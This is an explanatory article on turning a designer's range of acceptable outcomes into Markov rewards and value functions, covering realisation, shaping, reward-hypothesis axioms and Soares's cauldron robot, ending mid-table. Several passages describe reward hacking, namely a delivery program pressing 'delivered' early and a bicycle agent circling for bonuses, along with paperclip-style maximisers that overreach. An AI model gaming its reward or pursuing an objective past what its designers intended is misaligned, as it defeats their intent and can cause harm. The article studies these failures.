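# How a designer's acceptable outcomes are turned into the value function of a Markov decision process

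## Markov decision processes, value functions and acceptable outcomes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world where chance plays a part. It is the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. The agent's only aim is to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. People who design agents seldom want to maximize a quantity. They want a parcel to arrive some time in the afternoon, or a tank to hold roughly the right amount, and they would accept many different outcomes. To use an MDP, they have to translate that range of acceptable outcomes into numerical rewards.

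A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a delivery van, in this example, it is the van's position and the time. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as waiting or setting off. A *transition* is one step from a state s, through an action a, to a next state s′, and it has probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on s and a, not on anything earlier. This restriction is milder than it sounds. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a modeller can always enlarge the state to include the whole past.

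A *policy*, written π, is a rule that fixes which action, or which mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, one complete run of states and actions. Each transition brings a *reward* R(s, a, s′), a single number, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

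With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is fifteen steps ahead and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps ahead, so faster routes score higher. If every run has a known, limited length, γ can be 1.

The *value function* V_π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. Its companion Q_π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. An *optimal policy* has at least as high a value in every state as any other policy. Several policies may be optimal, but they all share the same value function, V*(s), and the same Q*(s, a). The Bellman equation ties V* to itself one step later:

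V*(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)], with the sum running over all next states s′

Under this equation, the best attainable value of a state is the average result of its best action, counting the reward for the next step plus the discounted best value of the state the agent reaches. This replaces a sum over the entire future with a calculation about one step. An algorithm can start from any guess at V and approach V* by applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Picking the action with the highest Q* in each state then yields an optimal policy.

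Suppose the van is at the depot at nine o'clock. If it takes the motorway, the parcel arrives too early half the time and inside the customer's delivery window the other half. On the back roads, it always arrives late. If the van waits until ten and then takes the motorway, the parcel always arrives in the window. Let the reward be 1 for arriving in the window and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. Then V* is 1 at the depot at ten. At nine, Q* is 0.5 for the motorway, 0 for the back roads and 1 for waiting, so V* is 1 and the optimal policy is to wait.

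### What a designer can call acceptable

The designer of the van's software has an *acceptable set*, the outcomes she would accept, which can be of different kinds. The simplest is a final state, such as the parcel being in the customer's hall at the right time, however it got there. A reward for entering that state is easy to write. She may instead care about the trajectory, and reject a punctual delivery if the van took a short cut past a school. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an instruction to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal in under twenty. A single transition is not enough to determine whether a run has met such a condition.

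A designer may also want a total, such as fuel burned over a week, to fall between two limits. The state must then include a running record of that total so the agent can use it to choose actions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions recent work that adds such a record, called a "stock", to the state to pursue goals of keeping a return within a range.

Some demands concern a distribution of outcomes, such as "late on no more than one day in twenty", which no single delivery can meet or violate. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences over distributions of the histories that a designer observes. Finally, the designer may approve policies directly, such as a short list of driving routines that her company has already vetted.

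A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, cannot express every objective a designer might have. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared seventeen ways of stating an objective, including temporal logic and rewards with a memory. Many of these formalisms can express objectives that others cannot. The researchers suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable to optimise in general, which helps explain why designers keep using the plain sum of rewards.

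### Equal and range realisation

Abel and colleagues make precise what it means for a reward to capture an acceptable set. They take a list of acceptable policies (deterministic ones, with no mixing of actions) and look at the value of every policy from the start state s₀. Two standards are possible:

- *Equal realisation*: all acceptable policies have the same value V_π(s₀), and every other policy has a lower one. The acceptable policies are then exactly the optimal ones.
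- *Range realisation*: every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable policy, but the acceptable ones may differ among themselves.

Any reward that achieves equal realisation achieves range realisation too. The converse fails, and for some sets no Markov reward achieves either.

The difference between the two standards affects what the agent does inside the acceptable range. Suppose the designer wants the agent to arrive between noon and two and has no preference within that window. A flat reward of 1 for any arrival in the window leaves a maximising agent indifferent between 12:50 and 1:00. A reward that peaks at one o'clock and slopes gently down on either side still ranks every arrival in the window above every arrival outside it, but it also makes the agent prefer 1:00 to 12:50. If the reward ignores fuel, the agent will burn any amount of it to arrive at 1:00 instead.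 The designer would accept either arrival time, but she may not accept the fuel use.

Discounting can break a realisation even when the reward looks right. Suppose a designer accepts any policy that is certain to reach a goal eventually, and sets a reward of 1 for reaching it. With γ = 1 this is an equal realisation, since every acceptable policy is worth 1 and every other policy is worth less. With γ = 0.9, a policy that is certain to collect the reward in five steps is worth 0.59. A policy that has a 90 per cent chance of collecting it in one step, and otherwise never reaches the goal, is worth 0.81. The unacceptable policy now has a higher value than an acceptable one, so even range realisation fails. The example supports Murphy's view that the designer is as responsible for the choice of γ as for the choice of reward.

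### One acceptable set, many rewards

Suppose that, for the van at nine o'clock, only arrival in the window is acceptable. A reward function that assigns 0 to early arrival, 1 to arrival in the window and 0 to late arrival ranks that outcome highest. So does one that assigns 0, 5 and 4.9. As long as the van can wait until ten, both reward functions lead it to act the same way, and both realise the same set of acceptable outcomes equally well.

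If the depot now locks its gates at half past nine, waiting is no longer possible. The remaining choices are the back roads, which guarantee arriving late, and the motorway, which gives an equal chance of arriving early or in the window.

| Reward for early, in window, late | Value of certain lateness | Value of the even gamble | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Gamble |
| 0, 5, 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.5 | Certain lateness |

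The acceptable set cannot determine which choice is right. It separates success from failure but does not specify how bad each failure is, which is most of the information the agent needs once success is no longer certain.

A full ranking of the outcomes would not be enough either. Rewards of 0, 5 and 1 put the outcomes in the same order as 0, 5 and 4.9, with early worst and late in the middle. But only the first set sends the van onto the motorway, because the expected reward there is 2.5, which is more than 1 but less than 4.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that noiseless comparisons between trajectories carry only ordinal information, which is insufficient in environments with chance.

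The designer's attitude to gambles determines the relative values of the outcomes. If arriving early has value 0 and arriving in the window has value 1, the value of arriving late is the probability p at which she would be indifferent between being late for certain and a gamble that gives arrival in the window with probability p and early arrival otherwise. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for early, in the window and late correspond to p = 0. Rewards of 0, 5 and 4.9 correspond to p = 0.98, so an agent that maximises expected reward would choose being late for certain over a 97 per cent chance of arriving in the window and a 3 per cent chance of arriving early. A designer who wrote 4.9 to mean "late is nearly fine" may not have intended that.

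In the classical theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a utility function represents preferences over gambles and is unique up to positive rescaling and an added constant. Abel and Ho conclude from this that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it refers to.

### Changes of reward that leave choices intact

Some differences between rewards make no difference at all. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c multiplies every value by c, and the order of policies stays as it was. Less obviously, a designer can add a certain kind of bonus to each transition. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this is safe when the bonus is a difference in "potential". Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, with Φ = 0 at states where a run ends. The new reward is

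R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This method is called *potential-based shaping*, and it works because the bonuses cancel along a run. The first two steps add γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and then γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)], so the two Φ(s₁) terms cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for a run of T steps, where the return changes by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes, either because Φ is 0 at the end of the run or, in an endless run with a bounded potential, because discounting shrinks it to 0. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it doesn't choose where it starts. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. This preserves the whole ordering of policies, along with equal realisation and range realisation.

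In the van's case, a designer could give the depot at ten a potential of 0.6 and every other state 0. Waiting now earns 0.6 at once, and the motorway trip that follows earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the total is still 1. The only change is that a learning agent gets early encouragement to wait, which is the usual purpose of shaping.

Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any bonus that isn't potential-based may make the agent settle on a policy that is suboptimal for the original task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus again on each lap. With a potential-based bonus and no discounting, the bonuses around a closed loop sum to zero. Bahrpeyma (2026) retells this standard cautionary example in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward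 Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, and adds that the classical guarantee for potential-based bonuses assumes a potential that stays fixed during training, whereas many current methods revise theirs as they go. Unlike scaling, adding the same constant to every step's reward can also change the optimal policy when the agent's choices affect how long a run lasts.

A designer who knows the odds in the environment has a little more freedom in choosing rewards. If the nine o'clock motorway trip is equally likely to end early or in the window, she could give both outcomes a reward of 0.5, instead of 0 for early and 1 for in the window, without changing the trip's expected reward. But if traffic improves and the trip ends in the window 80 per cent of the time, its expected reward is 0.8 under the original rewards and still 0.5 under the altered ones. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem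 because its terms cancel whatever the odds are.

Skalse and colleagues also show that knowing the designer's preferences between all possible lotteries over trajectories would determine the reward except for positive scaling, shaping with a potential that is equal at all starting states, and the rewards for transitions that can never occur. The choice between 0 and 4.9 for a late parcel falls under none of these exceptions, so it commits the designer to particular preferences between lotteries, whether or not she knows it.

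### From intention to behaviour

Between what a designer would accept and what an agent ends up doing there are five things that ought to agree:

1. what the designer accepts
2. what someone writes down or measures as the reward
3. the value function V that this reward induces
4. the policy that maximises V
5. the behaviour that the agent actually learns

Versions of this chain with fewer steps are common. According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at DeepMind distinguished an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). Adding V and the policy that maximises it between the design and revealed specifications helps to locate a fault, because a reward can match the designer's words and still rank policies wrongly, as in the discounting example.

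Turning acceptable outcomes into a written reward requires several decisions. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes starting from a task description in ordinary language, extracting the fundamental objectives, finding measurable variables that capture them, keeping an inexpensive subset of those variables, and fitting weights by asking people for their preferences. Each stage can lose part of what the designer wants. For example, the depot may record when the driver pressed "delivered" but not when the customer received the parcel. A reward based on the button is a *proxy reward*. A driver program that presses the button from the end of the street is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the designer would reject.

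Such a mismatch can stay hidden until a strong optimiser maximises V. Murphy cites Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an agent rewarded for each paper clip it makes. A weak optimiser with this reward would just make paper clips, but the optimal policy may be to convert the whole world into a paper clip factory.

Even when a reward is correct and its optimal policy is harmless, training may not find that policy. Rewards are often sparse, with zeros almost everywhere, and an agent that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. Abel and colleagues leave learning out of their analysis, so a reward that realises an acceptable set in their sense constrains the ordering of policies but does not guarantee which policy training will find. Subramani and colleagues argue that the entire ordering matters, not only its top, because training often stops short of the optimum. For example, in a small grid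 world with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best policy but does not distinguish between never leaving the starting square and walking into the fire, either of which a half-trained agent may do.

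## A list of acceptable policies in a two-state world

A designer who can list the policies she would accept still needs a reward that gives those policies the highest expected return. Abel and colleagues study this step with two characters. Alice, the designer, chooses a task and writes a reward function to convey it to Bob, a learning agent that maximises expected return. Alice may know every detail of the environment and think about the task in any terms she likes, but her reward function gives Bob a single number after each transition.

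The designer's reward succeeds if it gives her list of acceptable policies an equal or a range realisation. A two-state world is enough to show why some lists have neither.

### Why no reward favours only 12 and 21

The world has two states, s₀ and s₁, and Bob starts in s₀. In each state he can take action 1 or action 2, and either action moves him to the other state, so he alternates between the two forever. He has four deterministic policies, 11, 12, 21 and 22, where the first digit is his action in s₀ and the second is his action in s₁. Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state, so she accepts 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22.

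Let xᵢ be the reward for action i in s₀ and yⱼ the reward for action j in s₁. Bob is in s₀ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in s₁ at the steps between, so

V(ij) = xᵢ + γyⱼ + γ²xᵢ + γ³yⱼ + … = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

Adding the values of 12 and 21 uses each of the four rewards x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ once. So does adding the values of 11 and 22. Therefore

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)

If 12 and 21 were each worth more than 11 and 22, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards can make this happen at any discount factor, so Alice's list has neither an equal nor a range realisation. Whether Alice accepts action 2 in s₁ depends on what Bob does in s₀, but the reward for that action cannot depend on what he does there.

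The same thing happens in worlds that look less contrived. In a grid where the state is Bob's position, Alice might accept four policies: always go left, always go right, always go up, and always go down. No Markov reward ranks those four above all the others. Switching from policies to trajectories does not help. Abel, Dabney and colleagues show in their *Appendix* that, in the two-state world, no reward ranks the two-step trajectories "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" above "1 then 1" and "2 then 2".

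A list can also fail if it separates two policies that produce the same behavior. Suppose action 2 in s₀ keeps Bob in s₀ forever. Policies 21 and 22 then differ only in a state he never visits, so they have the same value under every reward, and Alice cannot get 21 accepted and 22 rejected. She seems to have little reason to want this, since she would never observe a difference.

Giving the reward memory fixes the first failure. If the state includes Bob's previous action, and he gets a reward of 1 whenever he takes a different action from last time, his best plan is to start with either action and alternate, which is how 12 and 21 behave. With γ = 0.5, that plan has a value of 1, and repeating one action forever has a value of 0. Abel and colleagues still restrict their study to rewards without memory. Such rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, and a reward that depends on the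 whole history is hard to learn from because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

### Three acceptable policies and one favourite

Now suppose Alice only wants Bob to use action 1 in at least one state, so she accepts 11, 12 and 21 and rejects 22. An equal realisation is still impossible. If the three acceptable policies all have value v, the identity above gives V(22) = v + v − v = v, so the rejected policy ties with them.

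A range realisation is easy. Pay Bob 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 2, with γ = 0.5:

| Policy | Does Alice accept it? | Value from s₀ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | Yes | 2 |
| 12 | Yes | 1.33 |
| 21 | Yes | 0.67 |
| 22 | No | 0 |

Every acceptable policy is worth more than the unacceptable one. But if Bob maximises value, he always picks 11, although Alice would have been just as happy with 12 or 21. For 12 to be worth more than 22, action 1 must give more reward than action 2 in s₀, and for 21 to be worth more than 22, it must give more in s₁. So 11 is the unique best policy under every reward that realises the list. The identity also means that at least one of 12 and 21 is worth no more than the midpoint between 11 and 22. In the table that policy is 21, which is worth 0.67, while the midpoint is 1.

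As with the van that burns any amount of fuel to arrive at 1:00, this does harm only if 11 has a drawback that Alice didn't consider.

### Finding a reward, or finding that there is none

For small worlds Alice need not search for a reward by hand. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that returns one whenever one exists and otherwise outputs that there is none. It relies on the fact that the value of a policy is linear in the rewards. For each policy π, let ρ_π(s, a) be the discounted number of times that Bob is expected to take action a in state s:

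ρ_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The value of π is then the sum of R(s, a) × ρ_π(s, a) over all states and actions. With γ = 0.5, policy 12 has a count of 4/3 for action 1 in s₀ and 2/3 for action 2 in s₁. These counts depend only on the environment and the policy, so the algorithm can compute them before anyone chooses a reward.

The unknowns are the rewards R(s, a) and a margin ε. For an equal realisation, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

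1. Collect the "fringe", meaning every policy that is off the list but differs from some listed policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the counts ρ for the listed policies and the fringe.
3. Require all listed policies to have the same value.
4. Require every fringe policy to fall short of that value by at least ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above 0, return those rewards. Otherwise, output that no reward exists.

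A problem that maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints is called a *linear programme*, and standard software solves it quickly. The rewards also need upper and lower limits, because otherwise doubling them all would double ε, and ε would have no maximum.

When the acceptable policies are 12 and 21, the fringe is 11 and 22. The constraints are V(12) = V(21), V(11) + ε ≤ V(12) and V(22) + ε ≤ V(12). Adding the two inequalities gives V(11) + V(22) + 2ε ≤ 2V(12). The right side equals V(12) + V(21), which equals V(11) + V(22), so ε cannot exceed 0. The algorithm therefore outputs that no reward exists.

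A range realisation drops the equalities and requires only that every listed policy have a higher value than every fringe policy. Abel and colleagues justify leaving out constraints on unacceptable policies further away with a standard fact about MDPs, that one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time without ever losing value. If the optimal policy were off the list, a path of such changes from a listed policy to the optimum would have to pass from the list to a fringe policy. That step would lose value, so the optimum must be on the list. A path from any unacceptable policy to the optimum must therefore enter the list from a fringe policy. That fringe policy is at least as good as the starting policy and worse than every listed policy, so the starting policy is also worse than every listed policy.

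With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but each has only 20 neighbours that differ from it in one state. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any numerical value. If Alice can use only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward that fits a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known.

### Random lists and a small grid

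To see how often lists fail, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random lists for each setting of a small world and ran the algorithm on each. The default world had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly drawn transition probabilities. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the length of the list and how much the listed policies differed. In nearly every setting, some lists had no reward. Many lists with no equal realisation had a range realisation.

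The clearest trend was that lists of dissimilar policies were harder to realise. The two-state world suggests why. If two acceptable policies differ in two states, and Bob visits both states under either policy, then any reward that makes both policies optimal must do the same for the hybrids that take one choice from each. The more the listed policies differ, the more hybrids there are, and a random list will rarely include them all. A list that someone wrote for a purpose might include them, so the experiment is better evidence that failures are common among possible lists than that they are common in practice. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be particular to the worlds they chose.

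In a second experiment, the researchers trained Bob in the textbook grid world, which is four squares by three and has a goal square and a fire square. In this world, 35 per cent of moves slip sideways. Alice accepted two very cautious policies. Under both, when Bob is next to the fire, he chooses a move at right angles to the useful direction and waits for a slip to carry him forward. The algorithm turned the list into a reward. The researchers compared this reward with the usual one, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, using Q-learning, a method that estimates Q*(s, a) from experience. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes, the designed reward quickly led Bob to one of the two listed policies, while under the usual reward he settled on a slightly different policy that was not on the list.

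The usual reward did what it was meant to do here. It makes slightly bolder policies optimal, and the appendix notes that neither set of policies is necessarily better. The fast learning is also less impressive than it looks, because Alice needs the exact transition probabilities and at least one complete acceptable policy to compute the designed reward. She could give Bob that policy and skip the learning. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and three colleagues raise the same worry that an intelligent agent has little left to work out if its goal is a list of behaviours.

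### One list in two worlds

Abel and colleagues proved that Alice sometimes cannot reuse her reward when the environment changes, even if a suitable reward exists for each environment separately. In their example, Bob moves from a start state to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, whatever he does. Once he is in s₁ or s₂, action 1 keeps him there in world X and action 2 moves him to the other. In world Y, the two actions swap effects. Alice accepts policies that take action 1 in s₁ and action 2 in s₂.

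In world X, those policies bring Bob to s₁ and keep him there, so a reward of 1 for being in s₁ and −1 for being in s₂ realises the list. In world Y, the same policies bring him to s₂ and keep him there, so the signs must be reversed, and no reward based only on Bob's state works in both worlds.

The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If Alice could give Bob a reward of 1 for taking action 1 in s₁ or action 2 in s₂, the same reward function would work in both worlds. Abel and colleagues suspect but do not prove that similar conflicts arise for rewards that also depend on actions. If Alice can list a finite number of environments that Bob might face, she can combine their constraints in one linear programme, which will find a common reward function if one exists.

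### The case for reward

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, a foundational claim in reinforcement learning, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. These failures seem to contradict it with only two states and two actions, which raises the question of why people believe it.

A defender can reply that Alice's list is not a goal in the ordinary sense, because goals concern what happens in the world and a policy is a means of making it happen. Alice wants to see Bob alternate between his actions, and a reward for that is easy to write as long as Bob can remember his last action.

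The reply generalises. Suppose a number u(h) measures how good each possible history h is, in such a way that the designer always prefers the higher expected u. Define the reward for a new step t after history h as the improvement that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to u of the whole history minus u of the empty history. Since u of the empty history is constant, maximising expected total reward is the same as maximising expected u. Any goal that can be represented by a function like u can therefore also be represented by a reward, provided that the reward may depend on the past.

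*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a much stronger claim than the reward hypothesis. It proposes that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that exhibits most if not all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. This claim about how intelligence arises could be false even if every goal could be expressed as a reward. A more modest point in favour of the reward hypothesis is that it has been very productive. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues against treating it as settled, but credits it with starting the research programme behind many of the field's best-known results.

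The defence is incomplete because a designer's preferences may not fit any u, and the reward that u yields may depend on everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues resolved both problems by working out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent.

### Five conditions on a designer's preferences

The analysis starts with a designer who compares probability distributions over histories. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary between transitions, can represent her preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, guarantee that a suitable utility function u exists. The fifth ensures that the reward does not depend on earlier transitions. A version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean is public.

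*Completeness* requires the designer to have a view on every pair of options, even if the view is that they are equally good, as when someone is equally happy with an apple or a banana. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses the possibility that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared. A city violates completeness if it wants its traffic lights to be both fast and fair but has no view on how much speed is worth how much fairness. Any reward function for the lights will contain an exchange rate between the two that the city never chose. A range of acceptable outcomes need not cause this problem, since "any of these will do" normally means that the designer is indifferent between them.

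*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. A designer who ignores small differences can easily violate it. Suppose the delivery van's designer picks the cheaper route when arrival times differ by less than five minutes, and the earlier arrival otherwise. Route A arrives at 1:00 and costs £10, B arrives at 1:04 and costs £9, and C arrives at 1:08 and costs £8. She prefers B to A and C to B because they are cheaper, but A to C because it arrives eight minutes earlier. No assignment of values to the three routes can agree with all three preferences.

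*Independence* requires a designer who prefers A to B to also prefer a gamble between A and some third option C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Both options in the first pair give $1 million 89 per cent of the time, and both options in the second give nothing 89 per cent of the time. The remaining 11 per cent is the same in both pairs, so independence requires the same choice each time. A designer who values raising a success rate from 99 to 100 per cent far more than raising it from 10 to 11 per cent also violates independence, and a cap such as "late on no more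 than one day in twenty" can violate it too.

*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a "safety first" goal that violates this requirement. Let A be a parcel that arrives on time, B a parcel that arrives late, and C a fatal accident. The designer considers any chance of C, however small, worse than certain lateness. A gamble between A and C is therefore worse than B if C has a positive probability and better than B if that probability is 0, so no gamble is exactly as good as B.

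The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that preferences that satisfy the other three axioms but not continuity still have a numerical form, but each outcome gets a ranked series of numbers. Outcomes are compared by the first number, and the next one matters only in a tie. The van's designer may not want preferences this strict. An agent that puts safety first in this way would give up every delivery to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, and a designer who lets the van out of the depot at all has probably accepted some break-even point without stating it.

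The last axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns time. Take any two futures A and B and any transition t that could come before them. The designer's preference between "t, then A" and "t, then B" must be γ(t) times as strong as her preference between A and B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step may weaken the preference, or erase it, but can never reverse it. In terms of u, this amounts to

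u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which has the same form as the return in an MDP, one reward now plus a discounted remainder.

Alice's list of 12 and 21 breaks this axiom. Let A be "action 2 in s₁" and B be "action 1 in s₁". She prefers A after action 1 in s₀ and B after action 2 in s₀, so one of the two opening moves must have reversed her preference. Goals about totals, such as finishing a game on a particular score, also break the axiom, because the best next move depends on the points already scored. The designer can often restore the axiom by adding the relevant history to the state, but this does not fix circular preferences.

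Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for extracting the reward from preferences that pass all five tests. The designer ranks single transitions, and the same transitions repeated twice in a row, from worst to best. Her indifference between gambles then places each one on a numerical scale, as it did for the late parcel, with "nothing happens" at 0. A single transition's position on the scale is its reward. If one delivery comes out at 10 and two in a row at 19, the second adds 9, so the discount factor γ for that transition is 0.9. The designer's preferences therefore determine γ, and she cannot choose it for convenience.

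Psychologists have documented since the 1970s that people routinely violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave while pursuing a goal is a separate matter from whether they can state the goal coherently. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it helps a designer less, because she has to supply the preferences herself and may find that hers violate the axioms.

### Adding a second number

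Bob can also receive several numbers at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each transition a vector of rewards and sets a minimum for the expected total of each component. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum, and there is nothing to maximise.

This handles the list that defeated a single reward. Action 1 earns (0, 0) and action 2 earns (1, −1), with floors of 2 and −8 and a discount factor of 0.9. The first component counts the discounted uses of action 2, and the second is the same count with a minus sign. Together the floors require the count to lie between 2 and 8:

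| Policy | Discounted uses of action 2 | Between 2 and 8? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0 | No |
| 12 | 4.74 | Yes |
| 21 | 5.26 | Yes |
| 22 | 10 | No |

With the second number, the maximum becomes a band, which directly expresses Alice's goal of "some of action 2, but not all of it".

Miura proves that this always works for lists of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visit counts ρ as an unacceptable one. Each policy's counts define a point, deterministic policies lie at the corners of the region of possible points, and a flat cut can separate any one corner from the others. One floor per unacceptable policy is therefore enough, and often fewer are needed. A single reward with a single floor is enough only when one flat cut separates all the acceptable policies from all the unacceptable ones. No flat cut does this in the two-state world, because the midpoint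 between 12 and 21 is also the midpoint between 11 and 22.

That shared midpoint also reveals a weakness. Suppose Bob tosses a coin at the start and follows 11 on heads and 22 on tails. His expected count of action 2 is 5, well inside the band, yet he is certain to follow a policy that Alice rejected. Miura's theorem separates only the policies on Alice's two lists, so floors on expected totals can also admit mixtures that appear on neither.

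Miura suggests that lists of this sort violate independence, whereas Bowling and colleagues say they violate temporal γ-indifference. Both can be right, because the axioms apply to different objects. If Alice judges policies only by their visit counts, a coin toss between 12 and 21 is the same as a coin toss between 11 and 22. Independence would require her to prefer the first toss to the second, but she can't prefer one of two identical things. If she judges whole histories, the tosses differ, since one always leads to alternation and the other never does. Independence then holds, and temporal γ-indifference fails.

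### Reward as a language

In 2021, Abel and colleagues treated reward as a way for Alice to express a task that she had already defined in some other form. Abel and Ho develop this into an analogy with linguistics, in which rewards are the syntax of a goal and preferences over policies are its meaning. Potential-based shaping is then like changing a sentence from active to passive, which changes its form but not its meaning. A list of acceptable policies that no reward can realise is like a thought that cannot be expressed in a particular language.

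The 2021 theorem establishes that some finite environments have a list of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. Their restatement, that every finite environment has such a list, is a little too strong. In a world with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest realises any list.

The analogy is most useful for comparing ways of stating goals, because a language can express a lot and still be awkward to use. Abel and Ho tabulate eleven goal languages by what they can express and what computations they support. Markov reward is among the less expressive, but it supports dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind the Bellman equation. Satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough, comes closest to what Alice wanted when she wrote a list. Abel and Ho rate it as more expressive than Markov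 reward but list the computations it supports as "unknown".

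## A robot rewarded for filling a cauldron to the right level

Alice could not turn her list of two policies into a reward. A designer who cares only about how things end up has an easier job, since she can pay the agent for reaching an acceptable final state. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, used a task of this kind to argue that the result can still go badly wrong. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its operators intend. His example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines that Mickey does this by writing a program with the utility function

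U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

The program looks for actions with a high expected U. In the film, the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods, which Soares considers a fairly realistic picture of what a capable system would do.

He gives two reasons. The first is that the function omits other things Mickey cares about. MIRI's transcript of the talk lists a few with illustrative scores, such as −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. The second, less obvious reason is that a broom that is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full can still raise its expected utility by becoming surer, even though the function has a maximum of 1 and gives no extra reward for extra buckets. The broom might add water in case there is a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

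### A band of acceptable levels

Mickey's function sets no upper limit on the water, so an obvious first repair is to add one. Suppose any level between 48 and 52 litres will do. The robot can pour, scoop water out, check the level or stop. Its gauge is imperfect, so the state contains its readings and actions so far, which determine how likely each level is. When the run ends, the robot receives 1 if the level is in the band and 0 if it isn't. There are no other rewards, and γ = 1. Every return is then either 1 or 0, so

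V_π(s) = 1 × P(in the band) + 0 × P(outside it) = P(the run ends in the band | s, π)

The value of a state is simply the probability of success from there.

This reward makes the robot indifferent between 48.5 and 51 litres, as the designer wants, but the robot still prefers policies that are more likely to succeed. Suppose the designer would accept any policy with at least a 99 per cent chance of success. The reward is then a range realisation of her acceptable set, but not an equal realisation. The robot prefers a policy with a 99.99 per cent chance of success to one with a 99 per cent chance, even if the first uses ten times the electricity and soaks the floor, because electricity use and a wet floor don't affect V.

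In a simplified model, some policy may succeed with probability exactly 1, and the robot then has nothing left to gain. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an earlier talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky that inspired Soares's, points out that real probabilities never reach 1, so a sufficiently advanced robot can always find something more to do. A weak robot might find nothing to do beyond checking the gauge again. Soares's program picks the best action it finds in a limited search time, so its plans become more extreme as its search improves.

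### Putting a price on effort

The designer can make the robot stop earlier by penalizing effort. Suppose the chance of success is 0.990 before any checks, and each check corrects 99 per cent of the remaining errors but carries a penalty of 0.001.

| Checks | Chance of success | Total cost | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
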